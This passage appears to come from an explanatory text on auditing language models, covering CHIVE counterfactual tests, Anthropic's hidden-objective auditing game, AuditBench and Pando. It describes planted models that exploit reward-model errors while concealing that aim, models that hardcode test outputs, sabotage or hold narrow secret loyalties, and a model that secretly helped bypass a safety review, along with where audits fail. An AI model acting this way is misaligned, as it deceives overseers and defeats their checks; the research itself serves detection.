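Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its performance much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 behaved almost like simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single wave. Replacing those units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

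### Visible weights and hidden mechanisms

Nanda and colleagues had all of the network's more than 200,000 weights from the start. That was many times the number of sums the network had to answer, and reading through the weights would have explained nothing. The researchers found the explanation by noticing that the activations rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased, and then working out which waves were involved. They say this took a great deal of manual effort, and that larger networks use more and larger mechanisms for much harder tasks.

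This work revealed a change that an auditor looking only at the accuracy scores would have missed while it was happening. By about pass 1,400, the network had memorised the training sums. Between then and pass 9,400, it gradually built the wave method, but its test loss stayed flat. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers.

Even this success partly depended on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on neural networks' mechanisms, notes that researchers usually work out a finished mechanism before looking for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues could measure the wave method's growth because they already knew which five frequencies to look for. They had no general way to predict when a network would suddenly improve.

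Two networks with perfect scores can have different mechanisms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work showing that transformers learn modular addition by one of two methods, which researchers call the "Clock" and the "Pizza". The Clock resembles reading the time, while the Pizza is less familiar but still understandable.

That wouldn't matter for a safety audit of this task, because an auditor can try all 12,769 sums in a moment and see every answer the network gives without understanding its weights. Understanding the mechanism becomes valuable when there are too many inputs to try, as with orbits or text, because the auditor may be able to use it to predict what the network will do on the rest.

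### Testing an explanation by changing the input

A good explanation of a network should therefore let us predict how its output would change if its input changed. Suppose two networks take 100 past positions of a planet as input and were trained only on orbits around one sun. One fits an ellipse to all 100 positions, while the other calculates a force from the last two. An auditor could test which is which by slightly moving one of the older positions and leaving the last two unchanged. This should change the prediction of the network that fits an ellipse but not that of the other network.

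In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues applied this kind of test to explanations of language models in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic.

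Karvonen and colleagues built an automated procedure called CHIVE to find such cases. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it. In each experiment, this model edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge then rates how well the experiments support the explanation. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

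Some of the findings matter for safety. In one case, a model secretly helped an employee get around a safety review, and the procedure traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model invented a file name because it was instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

The researchers expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong and don't assume that they are complete, so they rely on the measured effects of the edits. They turned these effects into questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change Gemma's answer. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They left out results in between, which is sensible because, with so few responses, chance alone will typically produce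 a difference of about 13 points if the true rate is 50% both before and after an edit.

Karvonen and colleagues used these questions to test three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions people can read. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the model's behaviour. In some runs it could use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma or for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

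The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. The orbit probes had the same problem, since finding the force in the activations did not show that the network used it.

The tools may still be useful for audits despite this result. They have helped in experiments where researchers planted a behaviour in a model, which is why Karvonen and colleagues chose them. The new test also kept the predictor from changing the prompt or the activations, because the predictor could then have found the answer by experiment. An auditor who can query a model, however, can try the edit.

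She needs a reason to try one edit rather than another. CHIVE's ideas come from behaviour that has already appeared in its samples, so it is good at explaining fairly common oddities. Like any search of randomly chosen prompts, it will usually miss a behaviour with a very rare trigger, leaving no example to investigate.

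## A language model trained to hide its objective

Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, gives gold's atomic number in an answer about wedding rings, and asks for a tip whenever it replies in German. An auditor could find these quirks by chatting with it, and experiments like CHIVE's could show which parts of a prompt trigger each one. She still wouldn't know whether the quirks had a common cause, so she couldn't predict what the chatbot would do on subjects she hadn't tried.

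*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, described a model with these quirks in March 2025. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had deliberately given it a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about its training to find out what was wrong with it.

### Teaching a model to please its graders

Companies usually train chatbots partly on human ratings. People rate a sample of answers, and the company trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict their ratings. The reward model scores many more answers than people could, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

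Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to health advice that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers used a language model to write 522,670 documents, such as blog posts and company memos, that presented the mistakes as the findings of a fictional Oxford study. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on these documents. After training, the model gave the right answers to multiple-choice questions about the documents an average probability of 90%, up from 42%, but it behaved much as before.

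Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes. It first imitated answers that exploited them, and then received rewards for producing its own. The researchers left the other five mistakes out of this training. According to the documents, reward models made these five mistakes by giving higher scores to Spanish answers that named a colour, Chinese answers that complimented the user, poems followed by a verse about the poem itself, and legal answers that told people to call 911 if they saw a crime, and lower scores to answers about the environment that mentioned climate change.

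The researchers also trained the model not to admit its aim.

### Why the five held-out mistakes matter

Marks and colleagues say that a model has an *objective* if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings that did not occur in training. This definition doesn't require the model to contain an internal statement of the objective, and it allows the model to have other, conflicting objectives.

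A model with 47 separate habits wouldn't meet this definition. Learning to put chocolate in recipes wouldn't lead a model to compliment people who write in Chinese. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the study, points out that the 52 behaviours are connected only by the claim that reward models rate them highly. The five held-out behaviours should have become more common if the model had learned to seek high ratings from reward models, and stayed about as common as before if it had learned only habits.

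The table shows how often the model exploited the mistakes when it had an opportunity.

| Stage of training | 47 trained mistakes | 5 held-out mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating answers | 33% | 34% |
| After rewards | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero partly because some recipes include chocolate anyway. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the held-out rate reached only 20%. The model therefore seems to have relied on what it had learned about reward models from the documents.

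In a second test, the researchers showed the model several news articles and asked about one of them. A different article reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as a preference for the word "riveting". In other versions, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists or other people. As training progressed, the model became more likely to follow the preference when it was attributed to reward models than to anyone else. This helps rule out the possibility that the model had merely learned to act out whatever the documents described.

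The evidence has some weaknesses. The answers the model imitated included a few examples of the held-out behaviours. The rate of held-out behaviours still rose when the researchers skipped the imitation stage, but the rewards could have reinforced a held-out behaviour that happened to appear alongside a trained one. In the news test, a model that had never seen the documents also came to favour reward models somewhat, and the researchers don't know why.

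Even at the end of training, the model exploited the held-out mistakes in fewer than half of the cases where it could have. Pleasing reward models was apparently one of several influences on its answers.

### Four teams and three days

The teams had about a day to look for anything worrying. The organisers then planned to tell them about one odd behaviour, the verses about the poem itself, and give them about two more days to explain it and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to work out that the model behaved this way to exploit reward models' mistakes, and identify more than 90% of the 52.

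Three teams of Anthropic researchers received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including about 80,000 training conversations and 4.5 million passages of other text. About 450 of the passages contained the invented documents, so someone who read 1,000 passages at random would have had roughly a 10% chance of finding one. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only query the model and had one day instead of two for the second part. The organisers included this team to check that simply querying the model wouldn't reveal its hidden objective.

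| Team | Access to the model | Training data | Hours until the key discovery | Hours summed over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher | Weights, with sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Larger autoencoder team | Weights, with sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| Team without autoencoders | Weights, but used only queries | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| Outside team | Queries only | No | Never (over 14) | Never (over 70) |

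The key discovery was that the model had learned about mistakes in reward models. Once a team knew this, it could get the full list of mistakes by searching the data or asking the model. The first two teams in the table began as one, but a member in New York made the discovery in 90 minutes, before most of the members in California were awake. The organisers split the team so that the others could still play.

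### Breaking activations into features

The two fastest and slowest successes both came from people using *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in a form that is easier to label. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at each token as a sum of *features*:

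activations ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed list of numbers, each f measures how strongly its feature is active, and b is a constant. Training favours accurate sums that use few active features.

For example, suppose b is zero, the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the available features are v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe the activations as 3v₁ + 4v₂ or as 5v₃. Both are exact, but training would favour the second because it uses only one feature. For their later experiments, Marks and colleagues used an autoencoder with a million features.

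The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers label each one by reading the training passages in which it is most active. If those passages are all about mistakes in reward models, the researchers call it a feature for such mistakes. An auditor who looks up a feature therefore also retrieves training data, which mattered in this game.

### How the teams solved it

The lone researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features active on its final full stop. After looking through almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

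The larger autoencoder team first chatted with the model and recorded its quirks. They found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. One of these led them to training conversations in which the organisers had accidentally left traces of private planning notes. Finally, the team wrote a prompt listing the quirks, and the eighth most active feature on it was about reward models' mistakes.

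The team without autoencoders wrote the first few words of the model's reply, as though the model were making private notes about what not to mention. They collected hundreds of continuations, some of which referred to reward models and an Oxford study. They were about to search the data for those terms when another search succeeded by luck. A training conversation had mentioned a fictional person named Carlos Mendoza, and one of the invented documents contained a different person with that name, probably because language models tend to reuse the same names.

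The outside team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy, its tendency to say what others want to hear, at 8.5 out of 10. But they couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each behaviour separately. The other teams could check this in the training conversations, which contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

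### Did the weights help?

The outside team lacked both the weights and the training data, and no team had the weights without the data. The game therefore can't show how much interpretability helped. The team without autoencoders succeeded using only queries and the data, so access to the weights wasn't necessary. Anthropic says access to the training data was crucial. This seems likely, but the outside team also had different people and less time for the second part.

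Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, tried an early version of the game with the same full access as the autoencoder teams, but he had not found the objective after nine hours.

Marks and colleagues then checked whether the lone researcher had needed the autoencoder. They searched the training data for the researcher's sentence using *semantic search*, in which a small separate model ranks passages by how close their meaning is to a query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so the feature may have responded only because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, rather than because it had exposed something the model was hiding.

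The autoencoder did better than semantic search when the auditor had only an example of the odd behaviour. A semantic search for the omelette recipe with chocolate finds more recipes. But when the model processed that recipe, a feature for reward models' mistakes was the 18th most active of the autoencoder's million features, so an auditor who read the top 20 would have found it.

The researchers also changed the activity of individual features and measured the effect on the probability of the odd text. The features for reward models' mistakes had some of the largest effects. This is better evidence than a linear probe provides, because it shows that changing the feature affects the output. But increasing a feature's activity made some behaviours less likely, which the researchers couldn't explain. They also chose the strength of the changes after seeing which settings worked best.

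Some query methods also worked. When the researchers started the model's reply the way the team without autoencoders had, 11% of continuations mentioned reward models or training on human feedback. When they asked the model to complete ordinary text about why "the assistant" behaved strangely, 57 of 500 completions (11.4%) attributed the behavior to reward models' mistakes. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked in 11 of 900 attempts, and adding random noise to its activations worked less than 1% of the time.

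These rates may be higher than an auditor could expect in other audits, because the researchers knew the hidden objective when they wrote the prompts. The model was also trained on the invented documents after its normal training, so it mentioned reward models' mistakes in 12 of 500 samples even when the prompt was empty.

### Automated auditors and an open copy

In July 2025, Marks, Bricken and colleagues tried the same game with AI agents instead of people. An agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least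 one success 43% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. They used the same invented documents, trained the model to exploit 46 mistakes and left five others out of that training.

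The result depended on the training method. The researchers trained one model on pairs of answers, making the answer that exploited more mistakes more likely than the other. This model also exploited the held-out mistakes more often. They trained the other model only to imitate high-scoring answers. It also learned to exploit the trained mistakes, though less strongly, and it exploited the held-out ones less than before. An auditor who tested only the trained behaviours could easily have concluded that both models aimed to please reward models.

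Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter caused the difference. It removed answers that showed a held-out behaviour, but may have kept some in which the model could have shown one and didn't. A model that imitates those answers learns not to show the behaviour. When a model is trained on pairs of answers, the behaviour is usually absent from both, so comparing them doesn't train the model for or against it.

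The model trained on pairs did poorly on the test with news articles. It followed reward models' new preferences only slightly more than people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original study, the gap had grown by 11 percentage points. This copy may therefore have learned a narrower objective, such as doing what the documents describe, rather than satisfying whatever preferences reward models have.

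After Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model not to admit its aim, it was also harder to interrogate. They tried having it write the user's side of the conversation and having it complete text about the assistant, and each method revealed almost nothing in 100 attempts. Completing text had previously worked 11.4% of the time, so its success rate clearly fell. Writing the user's side had worked only 1.2% of the time, and a method with that success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 30% of the time, so the new result may not reflect a real change.

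One white-box result was more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the invented documents. One of the 20 most active features at the start of replies from the model with the hidden objective also became active when that model exploited mistakes, such as by adding a country's population or recommending films. The same feature was active on the invented documents. In the original Llama model, however, it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor might have passed over a feature with that label. The researchers knew what they were looking for and didn't run a blind game, so it's unclear whether the feature would have helped.

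### Planted and unplanned objectives

Researchers plant an objective so that they have a known answer to check the auditors' reports against, just as Liu and Yang did when they planted flaws in stroke models. But here the training data also contained passages that stated the answer. All three successful teams got their breakthrough by finding those passages, and the model could recite all 52 mistakes when asked directly about the Oxford study.

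An objective that arises by itself may leave no such passages in the training data. A chatbot could learn to flatter users because flattering answers scored slightly better across thousands of ordinary conversations, none of which mentions flattery. Searching the data for a description of the aim would find nothing, and the model might be unable to describe it even if it tried. The features would also be harder to label, since researchers label them by reading training passages. Marks and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models, models that learned a planted behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples.

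The artificial setup also made the game harder in one respect, because the researchers trained the model not to reveal its objective. A model that develops an objective during ordinary training might readily reveal it, if it can describe it.

Some evidence concerns broad misbehaviour that nobody planted. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes models that became malicious on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to give bad advice on one narrow topic. OpenAI compared feature activity before and after the training. Several of the features that had increased most related to malicious characters, and they affected the misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that such features could distinguish the misbehaving models from normal ones, and suggested using them as an early warning. The method did not need any document describing the misbehaviour. But the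 researchers had a normal version of the model for comparison and already knew how the altered one misbehaved, and the misbehaviour was far easier to notice than a model adding chocolate to an omelette.

The held-out test could still help with an unplanned objective, but the auditor would have to design it herself. If she suspected that a chatbot aimed to please its graders, she could tell it about a new preference of theirs and see whether its answers changed more than when she attributed the same preference to someone else. She would need only to query the model, but she would have to think of the right objective to test, which the outside team failed to do in more than 70 hours of work.

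## Whether access to the internals improves an audit

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, every team that had the model's weights also had its training data, so the results couldn't show how much the weights had helped. Casper, Kolt and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should have both. Researchers have since built hundreds of models with planted behaviours to measure how much access to the internals improves an audit.

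### The case for more than queries

Casper and colleagues add *outside-the-box* access to black-box and white-box access. It covers information about how a developer built and uses a model, such as its training data and internal test results. They count the ability to train a model further as white-box access.

Their main argument is that a query can reveal a fault, but no finite number of queries can guarantee there are none unless the auditor assumes something about the inputs she hasn't tried. Suppose she suspects that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. She could ask it hundreds of questions and find no sign of this, yet it might still happen on the next one. With access to the activations, she could try to train a classifier to tell from them whether the user was conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the chatbot would have no information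 it could use to answer the two groups differently.

Finding no information about users' politics in a chatbot's activations would be strong evidence that its answers don't depend on them, but an auditor will rarely get this result. A good chatbot keeps track of what users have said, so its activations will nearly always contain their politics, whether or not it uses them to answer. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes for gravity. And if the classifier fails to find users' politics, it may have been too crude.

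Auditors can also use the weights in ways that don't require interpreting them. They can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would do most to produce a harmful answer. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through calculations on open models, then tried those attacks on the closed ones. Auditors can also train a model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove comes back. To prevent leaks, the developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their tools there.

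*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that a system's answers to an auditor's queries show directly what the system does, whereas the auditor has to interpret activations to learn anything about behaviour from them. This is true for the queries she tries, as long as the system doesn't behave differently during an audit.

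### Fourteen hidden behaviours

*AuditBench*, released in early 2026 by a group that included several Anthropic researchers, compares auditing tools on many models. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when someone asks about a specific law.

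The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 40,000 invented documents that described it and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, half of them more strongly than the rest. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of concealment, there were 56 models in total.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's instructions, and it usually had one extra tool. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 on each model. With ten guesses, an agent could list common chatbot faults and sometimes be right by luck, so the success rates are better for comparing tools than for estimating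 how often a real audit would succeed.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Completing ordinary text, in batches | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, in batches | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, in batches | No | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without batches | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another automated tester | No | 30.9% |
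| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were query methods from the 2025 game. In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent received all the answers together. These methods use only inputs and outputs, but the auditor must control the exact text the model reads, including the markers for whose turn it is. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so an outside auditor might have to ask the developer for access.

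One of the five white-box tools was a sparse autoencoder. Another, the *logit lens*, converts activations from partway through the network directly into words, as though the network had finished its calculation. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two tools used *steering*, which here meant adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards honest answers or confessions.

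These white-box tools helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, where the agent succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average, compared with 40.2% using chat alone. On models trained on demonstrations, the tools made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). After the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than without them.

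Averages slightly understate how well the better tools did. Steering towards honesty scored about 11 points below chat on the easiest models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51% there. Dropping the worst tool afterwards always raises an average, but even 51% is far below the 86.6% that the agent reached on the same models by completing text in batches.

The white-box tools also lost their advantage on models trained to give less revealing answers. This is more surprising, because one might expect such training to hurt query methods and leave the white-box tools ahead. *AuditBench* doesn't establish why this happened.

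The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

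Even the best tool, text completion in batches, led because of its results on the two groups of models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the other two groups. The tool prompts a model to continue ordinary text, and the researchers had recently trained the first two groups on ordinary text describing the models' own behaviour.

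### Evidence that the agent didn't use

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often didn't help the agent.

The agent sometimes hardly used the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered single-prompt text completion, the agent never used it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The batch versions did better partly because they made varied attempts for the agent.

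Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With summaries from the other automated tester, the agent found models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it found the models' hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 using chat alone. Agents with the summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them.

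The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

The same kind of evidence could help when the agent followed it up. On one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with two of the batch query methods. No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. Having the models write the user's side of a conversation did help, because they produced users who said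 they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tried making the same claim.

A more capable agent might use the white-box tools better. Greater capability would probably help with the programming example, where the agent overlooked available evidence. It would help less with the logit lens, which gave little benefit on any group of models.

### When asking would have been enough

A white-box tool can also look more useful than it is. If a model will truthfully describe its behaviour when asked, a tool that reveals the behaviour may add nothing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando*. They built 720 small models to separate what a tool adds from what an auditor could learn by asking.

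The researchers trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to answer a yes-or-no question after reading ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden, randomly generated rule that used between one and four of those facts. In one scenario, the question was whether to violate a safety policy, and a rule might require a yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

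A third of the models were trained to add the true reason to their answers. Another third learned to give a confident but false reason based on facts the rule didn't use, such as whether the user was authorised. The rest learned to answer only yes or no.

The auditor received a model's answers to ten random cases. GPT-5.1 used these, plus the output of one tool, to propose a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often the resulting predictions matched the audited model's answers.

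| What the auditor had besides ten answers | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

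When models gave true reasons, asking for them worked better than any white-box tool. Asking raised accuracy by 8.8 points and relevance patching raised it by 6.4, each with a margin of about two points either way. Without this comparison, relevance patching would have seemed to reveal something hidden. When the reasons were false, asking slightly lowered accuracy, and relevance patching was the best method.

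Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal auditor:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier answers and the stated reasons. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, which is ten percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the model would say, I is zero and so is the gain. The gain can't be negative for an ideal auditor, who would ignore a useless tool. Some tools made AuditBench's agent worse, which shows that it was not an ideal auditor.

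### Why gradients worked

Gradients and relevance patching both use the model's weights to estimate which facts its answer depends on. A *gradient* measures how much the balance between yes and no would shift if the network's internal representation of one fact changed slightly. Relevance patching is a more elaborate method. None of the other white-box tools in the table raised accuracy by more than half a point.

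Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in 80 models that decided whether to buy a car. They examined why the scores that each tool gave to the facts varied. For relevance patching, about 56% of the variation depended on whether the fact was part of the rule. For the logit lens, only 2% depended on this and 47% depended on which fact it was, so the scores mostly showed what the model had read.

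An auditor could have learned much of what the gradients showed by changing one fact at a time in her own queries. Pando's auditors couldn't do this because the researchers had picked the cases. With only three cases, relevance patching led by about ten points when reasons were absent or false, but the lead shrank as the auditor received more cases. Casper and colleagues similarly note that some attacks use many queries to estimate gradients that can be computed directly from the weights. On Pando's models, access to the weights may have helped more by reducing the number of queries needed than by revealing what the auditor couldn't otherwise learn.

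Knowing what kind of rule to expect helped about as much as plain gradients. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that assumed every rule was a decision tree and took a vote among all the trees that fitted the ten answers. It reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions without access to the models' internals. The ordinary program in the stroke audit had a similar advantage.

Gradients didn't solve the harder cases either. When a rule used four facts, every method was right only about 57% to 61% of the time. Relevance patching made the auditor much better at naming the right facts, but ten answers were too few to work out how the rule combined them. An AI research agent then spent 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. The best was one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching, and the agent found no new source of information in the models.

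### How the models were made

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on a small model with a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This assumes that the small model is easier to read, which it may not be. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that Pando's models had lost some of their general conversational ability, probably because their training was so narrow.

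Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models to follow the same rules with less damage to their general ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most ability. In 19 other models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirks more readily when the model scored higher on a test of general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest that Pando may have underestimated the logit lens.

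Testing a tool on a planted behaviour can also make the tool look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow training often leaves an idea active in a model even when nothing in the prompt mentions it. An auditor can then find the behaviour by looking for whatever seems out of place in the activations. The ordinary mistakes they studied usually came from something already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations seemed out of place.

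The results may also depend on the behaviour being audited. Wang and colleagues trained 163 models to let a patient's race, sex or age bias their medical answers, then asked an AI auditor to find the bias. All three white-box tools helped on models with a racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse on those with an age bias. Queries alone worked best on models that often mentioned the bias while reasoning aloud. Pando was built to control this difference between models.

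*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a newer white-box method, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and isolates the main change. The method uses the traces that narrow training leaves, but the auditor needs a copy of the earlier model, which perhaps only the developer has.

### Models that conceal better

AuditBench and Pando are good evidence that auditors with access to a model's weights shouldn't expect much from today's interpretability tools. They are weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. An auditor with white-box access can still do everything that black-box access allows, and neither benchmark tested attacks calculated from the weights or further training of the model, which were a large part of that case.

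Neither benchmark includes a model that behaves well whenever someone is checking. AuditBench's models avoid admitting their behaviour but still display it in the right situation. Pando's models may give false reasons, but their answers always follow the hidden rule. An auditor who asks the right questions can therefore see the behaviour in both benchmarks, which favours auditing by queries.

A model that hides nothing is easier still to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but a method that misses such models more than half the time could still catch three out of three.

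Queries do much worse when a behaviour rarely appears. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five query methods never detected a narrowly triggered loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to. *AuditBench* also cites an earlier game in which auditors with black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These failures support Casper and colleagues' claim that queries aren't enough, but they don't show that white-box tools would have succeeded.

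Further training may help where reading activations does not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that one such method worked on all seven AuditBench models it was used on. But the researchers had first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. The test therefore left out models that rarely show their behaviour, which an auditor limited to queries is most likely to miss.

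## Reading a model's internal states before release

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can check whether an auditor finds it. A company about to release a new model can't check an audit this way, because it doesn't know what hidden flaws the model may have. Anthropic was in this position in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model. Its auditors tested the model's behavior and also used a new tool that describes a model's activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the tool works and what the auditors found with it.

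### Turning activations into text

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *natural language autoencoder* translates one of these lists into a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model being audited. The *verbaliser* receives the activations for one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and describes them in fewer than 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activations.

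Training adjusts both models to reduce

error = average squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones.

The verbaliser's reward rises with the accuracy of the reconstruction, so it learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor most. The researchers measure this accuracy with R², as Liu and Yang did for their stroke surrogates, so a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a description could easily omit a fact that matters for safety.

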